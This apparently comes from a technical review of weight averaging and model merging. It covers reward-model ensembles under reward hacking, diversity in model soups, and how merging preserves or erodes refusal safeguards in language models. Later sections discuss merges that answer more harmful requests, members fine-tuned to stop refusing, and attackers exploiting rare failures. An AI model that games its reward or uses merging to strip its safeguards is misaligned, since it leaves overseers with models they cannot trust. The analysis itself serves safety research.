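Researchers have continued to average the weights of reward models. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) uses an average of six reward models as a baseline, alongside output ensembles of five, and *UMM-RM* (2025) builds merging into a reward model with several expert subnetworks. Work on why averaging helps has mostly studied output ensembles. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that if the reward models' errors are unbiased, training on a large enough ensemble gives the same result as training on the true reward. Reward hacking persists if the models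 share errors.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) calculates how much the shared errors matter, with a formula that matches Ueda and Nakano's without the bias term. If each evaluator's error has a variance of 1 and the average correlation between errors is 0.3, the variance of the mean error is 1 for one evaluator and 0.44 for five, and it never falls below 0.3 however many we add.

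Searching for high scores makes the remaining error more harmful, because a response can be chosen because it is overrated. If we generate K responses and keep the one with the highest mean score, and the errors are roughly bell-shaped, the expected overestimate is at most √(2v ln K), where v is the variance of the mean error. This formula leaves out any error that is the same for all responses to a prompt. For 100 responses, the limit is about 3.0 with one evaluator, 2.0 with five and 1.7 with infinitely many. Generating more responses raises all three limits.

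The evaluators' scores cannot reveal an error that all the evaluators share. If every evaluator adds two points to long answers, the scores look exactly as they would if long answers really were two points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that detecting such an error requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) makes the related point that all the reward models may err in the same way on responses unlike the training data.

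Using evaluators from different developers may not solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the average judgement of four evaluators, which were the model itself and models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, and accuracy on GSM8K improved at first. With further training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Weight averaging could not have combined these four networks because their weights have different shapes. It usually needs members that start from the same pretrained model, which makes them more likely to share errors.

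## How much diversity helps before averaging fails

Averaging can only remove errors that the models do not share, which is a reason to make the models as different as possible. An ensemble that averages outputs can use very different models, but a model made by averaging weights approximates that ensemble less well as the original models' weights move apart. If the ensemble explanation is right, more diversity should improve a weight average up to some point and then make it worse.

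### Why the gain should rise and then fall

The covariance term in Ramé and colleagues' decomposition favours members that behave differently, and the locality term favours members with similar weights. A simple example shows how the two combine. Suppose the predictions of two members are wrong by +d and −d, where d grows with the distance between their weights. Their ensemble is then exactly right. By the Taylor expansion, the merged model's output differs from the ensemble's by an amount proportional to the square of the distance. If that amount is 0.5 × d², the squared errors are:

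| d | Mean of the two members | Output ensemble | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 0 | 9.77 |

The merged model's gain over the mean member is d² − 0.25d⁴. It peaks when d is about 1.4 and disappears when d reaches 2. Beyond that, the merged model is worse than its members, although their ensemble is still perfect. For a real network, only experiments can locate the peak.

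### Wider angles and more varied runs

In the *Model soups* experiments, averaging two models' weights improved more on their mean accuracy when their fine-tuning directions formed a wider angle. Wortsman and colleagues also varied one setting at a time (the optimiser, the data augmentation or the learning rate) and averaged only the two models at the ends of the range. In most of these searches, that average beat every individual model in the range.

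A wider angle between two runs puts them further apart and also brings their average closer to the pretrained weights. If each run moves a distance r from the pretrained weights, then at 30° the runs are 0.52r apart and their average is 0.97r from the pretrained weights. At 90° they are 1.41r apart and their average is 0.71r from the pretrained weights. The larger gain could therefore come from diversity or from undoing part of the fine-tuning. Interpolating halfway back to the original CLIP had already improved accuracy on the shifted test sets, and five of the six test sets behind the angle result were shifted ones.

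At high learning rates, where the output ensemble outperformed the weight average, both methods did worse than at moderate rates. Even an ensemble gains nothing overall if its members differ mainly because some of them are bad.

Ramé and colleagues found a similar limit on OfficeHome. Averaging weights from separate runs worked better than averaging weights from a single run only if the separate runs used moderately different settings and started from the same final layer. With extreme settings, or with final layers that started from different values, the averaged model's accuracy could fall below the mean accuracy of its members, so bad members alone cannot explain the result. Ramé and colleagues conclude that the weights were too far apart.

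### Dividing one training budget among several runs

Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Soup*, measured what separate runs add to a language model. They studied mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses higher-quality data. Extending a single run eventually stopped helping and then lowered its scores, so they tried dividing the training among several runs:

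1. Make several copies of one pretrained checkpoint and train each on the same data with slightly different settings.
2. Keep a run only if its training loss is within 1% of the baseline run's.
3. Rank each run's saved checkpoints on validation data and average the best few.
4. Average the results across the runs.

Their analysis starts from the quadratic bowl and divides the noise into two kinds. Within-run variance measures how much the checkpoints of one run fluctuate around that run's typical position. Between-run variance measures how much these typical positions differ from one run to another. If the runs are independent and equally noisy, then:

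```
expected excess loss = bias
                     + within-run variance / (N × K_eff)
                     + between-run variance / N
```

N is the number of runs, and K_eff is the number of independent checkpoints that would reduce the noise as much as the checkpoints taken from each run. K_eff is usually smaller than the actual number of checkpoints per run because neighbouring checkpoints are correlated. The bias term depends on how far the average position of the runs is from the minimum.

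Suppose both variances contribute 3 units of loss, there are three runs, and K_eff is 3:

| Weights kept | Within-run part | Between-run part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Several checkpoints from one run | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| One checkpoint from each run | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Several checkpoints from each run | 0.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Averaging more checkpoints from one run leaves the between-run part at 3, while averaging across runs reduces both parts. Neither removes a bias that all the runs share, and adding weaker checkpoints can increase the bias.

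The main experiment used a model with 7.9 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active for each token. One run used the baseline settings, another changed the order of the data, and a third used a lower learning rate and a smaller batch. In the matched-budget comparison, each of the three runs got a third of the tokens that the single run got. The full-length comparison used three complete runs and so three times as much training. The team tested the models on 41 benchmark settings, then gave them identical supervised fine-tuning and tested them on another 16:

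| | After mid-training | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Best average of checkpoints from one run | 68.55 | 61.11 |
| Average of last checkpoints, matched budget | 68.43 | 61.05 |
| Trajectory Soup, matched budget | 68.72 | 61.39 |
| Average of last checkpoints, full-length runs | 68.67 | 61.23 |
| Trajectory Soup, full-length runs | 68.96 | 61.52 |

With the same total budget, averaging only the last checkpoints of several shorter runs did slightly worse than averaging checkpoints within one run, the opposite of the result in the example. The shorter runs had made less progress, and that bias can outweigh the reduction in variance.

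At a matched budget, Trajectory Soup beat the single run by only 0.17 points, while the averages from the three individual runs differed from one another by up to 0.21. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that the validation signal used to choose the checkpoints overlaps with the reported score, which could favour a method with more combinations to choose from. On a 2-billion-parameter model, the lead was 0.09 points. Trajectory Soup was ahead in both comparisons, but the gain from reallocating a fixed budget is small.

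Adding full-length runs had a clearer effect. The best score rose from 68.79 with two runs to 68.96 with three, 69.03 with four and 69.08 with five. The between-run term falls in proportion to 1/N, so 56% of the improvement from two runs to five should come with the third run and 83% by the fourth; the measured figures are 59% and 83%. By the same rule, going from one run to two should have added about 0.48 points, but two runs beat the best single-run average by only 0.24. Part of that shortfall arises because the baseline is the best run instead of the mean.

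Huang and colleagues also checked whether more runs helped only by supplying more checkpoints. They compared an average of 12 checkpoints from one run with an average of six from each of two runs that saved checkpoints half as often. The two-run average always did better, but the two runs used twice as much training in total.

Using more checkpoints did not always help. Soups did best with about 10 to 16 checkpoints in total, and adding weaker checkpoints eventually pulled the four-run soup below the best two-run soup. Averaging every checkpoint from three runs scored 68.60, while averaging only the best four from each run scored 68.96.

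### Two opposite findings about alignment

Trajectory Soup also supports the finding about angles. Huang and colleagues compared the main directions in which the weights had moved for each pair among five runs. The less aligned the directions were, the more the merged model gained over the average of the two runs' scores (the correlation between alignment and gain was −0.80). There were only ten pairs, all from the same five runs, and the 1% rule had already excluded any run that went badly wrong.

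Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) report the opposite in *Model soups need only one ingredient*. When they merged 2,415 pairs of the CLIP models from the *Model soups* experiment, well-aligned pairs improved, but poorly aligned ones often got worse.

Much of this conflict could come from the merging method. Model Stock averages the two fine-tuning updates in each layer, then multiplies the result by 2c / (1 + c), where c is the cosine of the angle between the updates. This factor is 1 if the updates point the same way, 0.67 at a cosine of 0.5, and zero if they are perpendicular, which returns the layer to its pretrained weights. A poorly aligned pair therefore loses most of its fine-tuning under Model Stock, regardless of how well a plain average would perform. The study also compared the merged model with the better of the two original models instead of their mean performance,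 and its detailed evidence on how the updates align came from one successful pair and one unsuccessful pair.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tested greedy soups, starting from the model with the best ImageNet accuracy and adding others only if their updates were similar enough to those already in the soup. This worked about as well as choosing models by validation accuracy, so similarity between updates can help to screen out unsuitable runs. The two findings are consistent if wider angles between updates help among compatible runs but very wide ones often indicate that a run has gone wrong.

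### Training specialists for longer

Longer fine-tuning gives models more time to diverge. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* measured the effect on specialists for five kinds of task, built from Qwen 3.5 language models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers found the training length that gave each specialist its lowest validation loss, then saved versions trained for a quarter of that length up to five times that length.

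Plain averages did best when the specialists had trained for only 25% to 75% of the length that was best for each one individually. At five times that length, average accuracy on mathematics, code, instruction following and multilingual questions had fallen by 14 to 23 points.

The loss barriers between these specialists stayed below 0.35, which the researchers call moderate and attribute to LoRA. But a rise of 0.35 in cross-entropy means that the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 30%. The barriers also describe only pairs of specialists, while the merged model combined all five.

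TIES drops small weight changes and resolves sign conflicts before averaging the rest. It did best when the specialists had trained well past their individual optimum, with best scores 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than when it merged them at that optimum. The researchers suggest that longer training reduces bias and increases variance, and that TIES removes much of the extra variance before averaging.

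TIES also weakens changes less than plain averaging does. If only one of five specialists changes a weight, the plain average keeps a fifth of that change, while TIES can keep all of it. Comparing the two methods therefore doesn't isolate the effect of variance reduction. The result may also depend on how the specialists are trained. Horoi and colleagues found in 2025 that training CLIP and the language model T5 for longer made merges worse, even with TIES.

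### Flatter members make more similar errors

Favouring flat minima can make the members' predictions less diverse, even though it might ease the conflict by letting the members be further apart. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-diversity tradeoff*, trained output ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks with SAM and varied how strongly it favoured flat minima. Flatter networks were individually more accurate on corrupted images, but they disagreed less, so combining them removed a smaller share of their errors. The pattern held on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and for three measures of diversity on CIFAR-10.

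Their remedy, SharpBalance, seeks flatness for each ensemble member on a different part of the training data. This made the networks both fairly flat and fairly diverse, and improved the ensembles on ordinary and corrupted images.

These experiments used output ensembles, so they do not show how well the networks' weights would average. But the trade-off fits the earlier OfficeHome results, where SAM improved single models but made their weight average worse.

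### When pushing for diversity backfires

Deliberately increasing diversity can do harm even in output ensembles, which average predictions and so put no limit on the distance between weights. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 output ensembles of image classifiers with a term added to the loss that rewarded or penalised disagreement. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. It made 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks worse and did not significantly change another 29%. On ImageNet, a strong reward for disagreement lowered accuracy from 71.49% to 70.16%.

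Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to the many confident, correct predictions that large networks make. Suppose two models each give the right answer a probability of 0.98. The ensemble's loss is about 0.02. If we force their probabilities 0.2 apart, the best they can do is 1 and 0.8, which average 0.9 and give a loss of about 0.105. The models cannot cancel each other's errors because no probability can exceed 1. When networks predict unbounded numbers, one can be too high and the other too low, and large ensembles of such networks did benefit from encouraging diversity. Label smoothing also reduced the harm that encouraging diversity did to large classifiers.

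Networks can be diverse without being less accurate. In a second experiment, Abe and colleagues found that combining networks with different designs but similar accuracy worked slightly better than combining networks of a single design. Choosing stronger networks helped much more, even though their predictions were more similar.

*How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) replies that members still have to disagree for an ensemble to beat each of them, and that the harm comes from penalties that affect correct and incorrect predictions alike. This is close to Abe and colleagues' explanation, so it narrows their conclusion without contradicting it. SharpBalance is a stronger counterexample to any general claim that large networks cannot benefit from more diversity, because it improved ensembles of ResNet-18, one of the large networks Abe and colleagues used. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*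 (2026) also found that more diverse ensembles of image generators gained more, especially when the members were weak or specialised.

No method yet reliably creates useful disagreement between models. One approach trains each new model more heavily on its predecessors' mistakes, but *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that this is likely to teach the new model misleading clues when few mistakes remain. Forcing models to differ can also make them less accurate and move their weights too far apart for averaging to work.

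### A soup from one fine-tuned model

If the gains of a soup come from combining diverse members, a single fine-tuned model should not be able to reproduce them. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried to do so with a method called MonoSoup, which edits one model without any further data or training:

1. In each layer, subtract the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned weights.
2. Use singular value decomposition to write this change as a sum of simple components, ordered from strongest to weakest.
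3. Divide the components into a strong group and a weak group, at a point that depends on how evenly their strengths are spread.
4. Multiply each group by its own factor, and add the result back to the pretrained weights.

The factors are:

```
weak factor   = ρ + (1 − ρ) × c
strong factor = 1 − weak factor
```

ρ is the squared ratio of the weak group's strongest component to the strongest component overall, and c² is the weak group's share of the total squared change. If ρ is 0.04 and the weak group's share is 9%, then c is 0.3, the weak factor is about 0.33 and the strong factor is about 0.67.

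The team applied the method to 70 of the CLIP models from the *Model soups* experiment. The results for four of them were:

| Fine-tuned model | ImageNet, before | ImageNet, after | Shifted sets, before | Shifted sets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on ImageNet | 80.38% | 80.34% | 47.96% | 48.94% |
| Worst on ImageNet | 74.99% | 77.38% | 38.64% | 45.22% |
| Best on shifted sets | 78.11% | 78.21% | 50.67% | 50.91% |
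| Worst on shifted sets | 76.53% | 78.03% | 36.71% | 42.78% |

Editing with a manually chosen dividing point raised the third model's accuracy on the shifted sets to 51.60%, above the greedy soup's 50.7%. But that model was already level with the soup before editing, and a developer would have needed the results on the shifted sets to find it. Its ImageNet accuracy after editing was 2.7 points below the soup's. A developer could have chosen the model with the best ImageNet accuracy instead, but the automatic method gave that model only about a third of the greedy soup's gain under distribution shift and none of its gain on ImageNet.

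MonoSoup raised the GSM8K accuracy of three fine-tuned versions of a 0.6-billion-parameter language model by 0.7 to 1.1 points. Merging pairs of these versions with Model Stock gave similar scores.

MonoSoup needs only one fine-tuned model, but it also uses the pretrained one. The two factors always add up to 1, so setting both to one half would give weights halfway between the pretrained and fine-tuned ones. The method is therefore a more selective form of the interpolation that Wortsman and colleagues used. The selectivity seems to matter, because giving both groups the same factor produced inconsistent results on a larger CLIP model, and removing the weak group lowered accuracy on ImageNet and the shifted sets.

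These results suggest that some of a soup's gain under distribution shift comes from restoring abilities that fine-tuning weakened, rather than from cancelling differences between fine-tuning runs. They are still compatible with the ensemble explanation, because the pretrained and fine-tuned models make different errors and can serve as two diverse ensemble members. The greedy soup still beats the edited ImageNet winner by 0.7 points on ImageNet and 1.8 on the shifted sets, which is evidence that combining separate runs also helps.

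## What diversity theory predicts for safety behaviour

Averaging keeps the traits that all the members share and weakens those they do not, whether good or bad. If this also applies to safety behaviour, a merged model should still tend to refuse harmful requests when every member does. Lapses and safeguards found in only one member should both weaken.

These predictions are inferences, because the theory of ensemble diversity is about prediction errors and nobody has proved that it applies to refusals. The predictions also assume that the members are close enough for their average to work on ordinary tasks.

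### A test with planted shortcuts

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, tested the general claim by planting shortcuts in film reviews. They inserted special tokens so that a simple rule about them revealed whether a review was positive, and taught each of six copies of BERT a different rule. The average of all six scored close to chance on every rule but classified ordinary reviews slightly better than the individual copies did. In another test, two copies shared one rule and each had one of its own. Their average kept the shared rule, with a small loss of accuracy, and mostly lost the other two.

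A single model trained on all the data learned most of the rules. A developer who wants one model with the safeguards of several models may therefore do better to train it on their combined safety data than to merge the models.

The researchers also fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2, a small language model, on 3,000 news passages each, 1,000 of them shared by all three. They measured memorisation with a likelihood ratio, which is 1 for the original model and falls as a model memorises more. Each copy scored 0.22 on its own passages. The average of the three scored 0.24 on the shared passages and about 0.66 on passages that only one copy had seen, so some memorisation of those remained.

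Shared skills depended on similar weights and unshared skills on different ones, according to an estimate of which weights mattered for each skill. The models were small and none of the skills was refusal, but the experiments show that plain averaging keeps a flaw if every model being averaged has it.

### Refusal as a margin

Suppose a language model can start its answer to a harmful request in only two ways, by refusing or by complying. Its refusal margin is the logit for refusing minus the logit for complying. A model that always picks the more likely option refuses when the margin is positive.

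An output ensemble that averages logits also averages the margins. With two members that refuse and one that complies, the result depends on how strongly the third one complies:

```
(4 + 4 − 4) / 3   =  +1.33   refuses
(4 + 4 − 10) / 3  =  −0.67   complies
```

Two of the three members refuse in both cases, so the result depends on how strongly each member favours refusing or complying, as well as on how many refuse. An overconfident classifier can dominate an average in the same way.

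Refusals can also become less reliable without disappearing. If the model samples its answer from its probabilities, it refuses 98% of the time at a margin of +4, 79% at +1.33 and 34% at −0.67.

Averaging probabilities instead of logits limits the influence of any one member, because no probability can fall below zero. The probability of refusal would then be about 66% in the first case and 65% in the second, and a majority vote would refuse in both. A merged model approximates both logit averaging and probability averaging when its members are close together, but the two methods disagree here, so it cannot match both. With margins as far apart as +4 and −10, the approximation may not hold for either.

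A weight average can also differ from an ensemble because of the way it treats features that only some members have. In the simplified two-layer network, a feature that two members out of three use counts 2/3 in the output ensemble and (2/3)² = 4/9 in the weight average. Suppose that all three members have a general tendency to comply, worth −4, and that two of them also have a safeguard worth +8. Their margins are again +4, +4 and −4, and combining them gives:

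```
output ensemble:   2/3 × 8 − 4  =  +1.33   refuses
weight average:    4/9 × 8 − 4  =  −0.44   complies
```

The tendency to comply keeps its full strength because every member has it. The safeguard must keep more than half its strength to outweigh this tendency. It does so in the ensemble but not in the weight average. Fine-tuned models only partly follow the squared rule, so the result for a real merge could lie anywhere between these two outcomes.

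### Five ways to hold a safeguard

The same numbers give a prediction for each of five situations. The last column assumes that the two-layer rule holds exactly.

| Where the safeguard comes from | Members' margins | Output ensemble | Weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited from a common ancestor and left intact | +4, +4, +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Learned separately in similar weights | +4, +4, +4 | +4 | +4 |
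| Learned separately in different weights | +4, +4, +4 | +4 | −1.33 |
| Held by one member only | +4, −4, −4 | −1.33 | −3.11 |
| Removed by one member | +4, +4, −4 | +1.33 | −0.44 to +3.11 |

Suppose a developer fine-tunes one chat model separately for medicine, law and programming, and all three specialists still refuse harmful requests. Their output ensemble refuses because each specialist's margin for refusing over complying is positive, so the average margin is too. The weight average should also refuse, because all three specialists inherited the weights behind refusal from the chat model and fine-tuning barely changed them.

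The merged model might refuse more reliably than the specialists. If their updates are equally long and perpendicular to one another, the average is 0.58 times as far from the chat model as each specialist. But if all three runs weakened refusals by moving the weights in the same direction, the average keeps that shared movement in full.

A safeguard can also weaken when the weights it depends on stay the same. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites earlier work in which freezing the safety-related weights during fine-tuning did not ensure safety. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) found something similar for facts, in an unusual setting where each weight had to stay within a small interval. Two copies of a model learned different facts by changing different layers, and both sets of changes were then added to one model. Although no weight was changed twice, recall fell from 35%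 to 23% for one set of facts and from 39% to 15% for the other. Changing one layer alters the inputs to the next layer, and those inputs may no longer suit what the next layer has learned.

When several runs start from one pretrained model and use the same safety data, each will most likely learn the safety behaviour separately, but in similar weights. Ensembling and weight averaging should then both keep the refusals and weaken each run's own lapses. If one run has a margin of −1 on an unusual prompt and the other two have +4, the ensemble's margin is +2.33. The weight-averaged model's margin should be close to that, because the runs differ little.

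If the three members learned their safeguards separately, in different weights, every member refuses and so does the output ensemble. In the weight average, each safeguard comes from only one of the three members, so by the two-layer rule it keeps 1/9 of its strength. Together the safeguards contribute 3 × 8/9 = 2.67, which is less than the 4 they have to outweigh, and the merged model complies with a request that every member would have refused. This is the same kind of loss as in the two-unit network whose average returned only half of each input.

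The loss would be smaller if each safeguard depended on changes to a single layer. Each would then count 1/3, and the three would add up to the full +8. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) found a partial loss of this kind when merging models fine-tuned for translation. Fine-tuning had made the models' upper layers more different, and averaging weakened the features each model needed to produce its own language. The structure the models shared remained fairly compatible.

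If only one member has a safeguard, both methods should weaken it, and weight averaging should weaken it more. A strong safeguard can still survive in an output ensemble, since margins of +10, −4 and −4 average +0.67. In the weight average, the same safeguard would raise the margin from −4 by only 14/9 = 1.56, instead of the full 14, and the model would comply. *In-Cell Learning* suggests how large the loss can be: in a version of its experiment where two copies could change the same weights, averaging cut recall of their own facts from 94.4% to 20.5%.

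**Removed by one member.** Some developers fine-tune chat models specifically to stop them refusing. If one member in three has had this training, the output ensemble's margin is +1.33 in the example. The weight average depends on how the training removed the safeguard:

- If it erased the safeguard from one layer, 2/3 of the safeguard remains in the average and the margin is +1.33, as in the ensemble.
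- If it erased the safeguard from both layers, 4/9 remains and the margin is −0.44.
- If it left the safeguard in place and added a new feature worth −8 across both layers to override it, only 1/9 of that feature remains and the margin is +3.11.

A weight average could therefore be either more or less vulnerable than an ensemble to a member that no longer refuses.

### Why a mean score can mislead

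As with majority votes, averaging more members helps only on prompts where the typical member refuses. Suppose the refusal margin varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2, and its mean is +0.5 for one harmful prompt and −0.5 for another. A single run refuses the first prompt 60% of the time and the second 40%. An ensemble of 16 independent runs refuses the first 84% of the time and the second 16%.

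The mean refusal rate is 50% in both cases, so a test that reported only the mean would show no change. But the second prompt now gets a harmful answer much more reliably. *Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* (2023) shows the same split for image classifiers. As the ensemble grew, accuracy rose on images that a very large ensemble would classify correctly and fell on the rest.

Rare failures also matter more than a mean score suggests, because an attacker can try many prompts and needs only one to work. If a model refuses 99.9% of harmful prompts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. If the refusal rate falls to 99%, a drop of 0.9 points that would look minor on a benchmark, that chance rises to about 63%.

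Song and Zheng report that models interpolated between two endpoints often beat both on overall measures of human preference. They also warn that overall safety scores are not enough, because a merged model's safety may vary with the capability being tested.

Refusals can also disappear suddenly as the weights change. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) moved the weights of aligned chat models by increasing amounts and measured how often attacks succeeded. Safety stayed the same close to the original weights and then collapsed almost like a step function. Larger models had wider safe regions. The collapse could happen if the margins on many prompts shrink steadily, without changing any answers, and then cross zero at about the same point. A merge that passes a safety test may therefore be close to failing it.

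The direction in which the weights move affects safety, as well as the distance. According to *AsFT* (2025), a model stays safe when its weights move far along the line between its unaligned and aligned versions, but in harmful directions it stays safe only if they move a little. A merge also moves the weights all at once, and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that a single large step can take a model out of the safe region when many small updates might not.

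Finally, a flaw that all the members share acts as bias, so averaging cannot remove it. If a prompt gives every member a margin of −2, the ensemble's margin is also −2.

The flaw has to be the same in each member. If a response can open in more than two ways, two members that comply differently could average to a refusal, just as two different wrong answers averaged to "dog" in Lin and colleagues' example.

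### Where the analogy is weak

Ramé and colleagues assume that the averaged models are identically distributed. This is reasonable for several runs of one safety recipe, but not for a merge of a medical model, a programming model and a model trained to stop refusing, because their developers trained them for different purposes.

In such merges, the differences between members are not noise around a common behaviour, so cancelling them does not necessarily improve the model. The prediction that a safeguard found in only a minority of members will fade then rests only on the arithmetic of averaging. In *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) call merging models trained on different tasks the most challenging and least understood case. Their theory bounds the mean loss over all the tasks, so even a good bound would allow serious failures on a few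 prompts.

Counting members also leaves out how much training changed each one's weights. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) averaged two versions of a small language model, one trained to grade how harmful a prompt is and the other to refuse harmful prompts. Each skill came from one of the two models, but the merged model kept most of the refusals and lost most of the grading. The refusal training had changed each layer four to five times as much as the grading training had. When the researchers retrained the refusal model on less data to make its update smaller, plain averaging still lost most of the grading, so the size of the update does not fully explain the loss.

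Many popular merging methods are not averages. Task arithmetic gives the mean only when its scale λ is one divided by the number of members. Suppose two members keep an ancestor's margin of +4 and the third member's update lowers it by 8. If the effect is proportional to the size of the update, the merged margin is 4 − 8λ. This is +1.33 for the mean of the three models, zero at λ = 0.5 and −4 at λ = 1, where the two members that refuse provide no protection. If the three updates are perpendicular and of equal length, λ = 1 also puts the merged model 1.73 times as far from the ancestor as each member, which could be outside the safe region.

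TIES can keep a large change from a single member in full, so merging does not necessarily weaken a lapse or safeguard found in only one member. TIES can also discard a safeguard that consists of many small changes. In Choudhary and colleagues' merge, the larger refusal update determined the direction of change in 73.5% of the cases where the updates would have moved a weight in opposite directions. Li and colleagues prove that this kind of pruning tightens their bound by suppressing differences between tasks, but those differences may include a safeguard.

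Treating refusal as a single margin is also a simplification. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* cites work in which refusal depends on several directions in a model's internal features, and refusal rates drop when a prompt avoids the tokens that activate those directions. A merge could preserve some directions and lose others, so the merged model might still refuse blunt requests but comply with disguised ones.

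### Results that would refute the predictions

A fair test would use the same harmful prompts on each member, an ensemble of the members' outputs and a plain average of their weights, and record the refusal margins as well as the answers. If the ensemble refuses and the merged model complies, averaging the weights caused the failure. If both comply, the members' outputs are enough to explain the failure. The merged model must also still perform well on ordinary tasks, because otherwise the failure could be part of a general collapse rather than specific to safety.

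| Prediction | Experiment | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Intact inherited refusals survive | Merge specialists that refuse as reliably as their common ancestor | The merged model often complies where all the specialists refuse |
| A lapse peculiar to one run fades | Merge several runs of one safety recipe and use prompts on which only one run complies | The merged model complies as often as that run |
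| Safeguards learned in different weights can be lost | Teach each copy to refuse by training different layers, then merge more and more copies | The merged model always refuses as reliably as the ensemble |
| A minority safeguard fades, and fades faster in a weight average | Give a new safeguard to one, two and then all three members | The margin does not depend on how many members have the safeguard, or is the same for both methods |
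| The strength of a removal matters | Keep two members fixed and train the third to comply more and more strongly | The result depends only on how many members refuse |
| Shared flaws remain | Use attacks that work on every member in the same way | Averaging more members regularly blocks the attacks |

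## What measured merges did to safety behaviour

Merges of real models provide evidence about most of these predictions, although the researchers were usually studying other questions. They typically give a model a list of harmful requests and measure its harmful response rate, the share of requests it answers instead of refusing. Many papers call this the attack success rate, even when the requests contain no attack.

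### Members that mostly refuse

If all the models in a merge inherit intact refusals from one ancestor, the merged model should refuse too. Consistent with this, *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) found that pairwise merges of five task models built on Llama 2 answered almost none of the undisguised harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard list. But such requests are an easy test, and merging may have shrunk the refusal margins without changing any answers.

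Models that usually refuse can also produce a merged model that refuses less than any of them. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, combined WizardLM-13B, a general chat model, with a programming model fine-tuned from the same Llama 2 base. The chat model answered 28.25% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench collection, and the programming model answered 15.5%. The model produced by merging them with task arithmetic answered 37.0%.

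An output ensemble of the two would probably have done better. In the simple margin picture, an ensemble that averages logits refuses whenever both members refuse. It could answer at most 28.25% + 15.5% = 43.75% of the requests, and only if the members never answered the same one. To reach the merged model's 37.0%, it would need at least 85% of the requests answered by only one member to have a larger margin for answering in that member than for refusing in the other. The merged model also did worse than both members on a second test, SORRY-Bench, where it answered 35.6% of requests and they answered 32.4% and 12.4%.

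This fits the prediction that averaging can lose safeguards that the members learned in different weights, but nobody checked which weights held these two models' safeguards. Task arithmetic with a tuned scale also does not necessarily produce the mean of the weights. The programming model's low score may partly reflect limited ability, because a model that writes useless answers can pass a safety test without refusing anything.

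### One member with most of the safeguards

Specialist models often refuse less than general chat models do. Hammoud and colleagues gave an early warning about merging specialists in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024). According to Choudhary and colleagues, the paper found that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise the safety of the result.

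Ma and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3 show how much of the safety can remain. They merged an instruction-tuned chat model with a mathematics model and a programming model, all with 8 billion parameters and descended from the same base. On HarmBench, the three answered 21.5%, 42.0% and 61.25% of the harmful requests. The merged models' harmful response rates were:

| Members | Mean of the members | Task arithmetic | TIES | Model Stock | LED-Merging |
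|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat and mathematics | 31.75% | 26.50% | 35.75% | 36.00% | 21.00% |
| Chat and programming | 41.38% | 38.00% | 45.00% | 17.25% | 14.75% |
| All three | 41.58% | 32.00% | 41.25% | 23.25% | 20.75% |

No merge was as unsafe as its least safe member. With task arithmetic, every merged model was less safe than the chat model but safer than the average member. Merging diluted the safeguard, as we would expect when it comes mainly from one member.

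Under task arithmetic, the harmful response rate fell from 38% to 32% when the mathematics model was added to the chat and programming models, although the addition should have diluted the safeguard further. The most likely reason is that the three-way merge was partly broken. It solved only 13% of the GSM8K word problems, while the chat and mathematics models had each solved about 80%. A model that fails at most word problems may also fail to give usable answers to harmful requests.

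Ma and colleagues report an extreme case of the same effect. When they used Model Stock to merge the 13-billion-parameter models, some of the merged models stopped following instructions altogether. These models "refused" harmful requests only in the sense that they answered nothing properly, so the team left their safety scores out of the comparison.

Ordinary merging of two Mistral models produced models that answered more harmful requests than either original. The chat model answered 54.75% of the HarmBench requests and the mathematics model 46.0%, while the merged model answered 55.75% with task arithmetic and 62.0% with TIES. Averaging can amplify the more common tendency, as majority voting does, but both original models were almost evenly split between answering and refusing. It is unclear from these figures alone whether merging amplified a tendency to answer or damaged the safeguards.

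### Separating the weights that matter for safety

LED-Merging tries to stop updates for different tasks from interfering. It scores each weight by its importance to a task:

```
importance = mean over examples of | weight × slope of the loss for that weight |
```

This estimates how much setting the weight to zero would change the loss. The method then works as follows:

1. Compute the scores in the base model and in each fine-tuned model, using examples of that model's task. For the chat model, the task is safety.
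2. For each task, select the weights that rank highly in both the base model and the fine-tuned model.
3. Drop every weight that two or more tasks selected.
4. Scale the fine-tuned changes to the remaining weights and add them to the base model.

Each surviving change comes from only one member, so averaging doesn't shrink it. The contested weights keep their base values, and there are many of them. Ma and colleagues found that the top 20% of weights for safety overlap heavily with the top 20% for mathematics or programming, especially in the attention layers.

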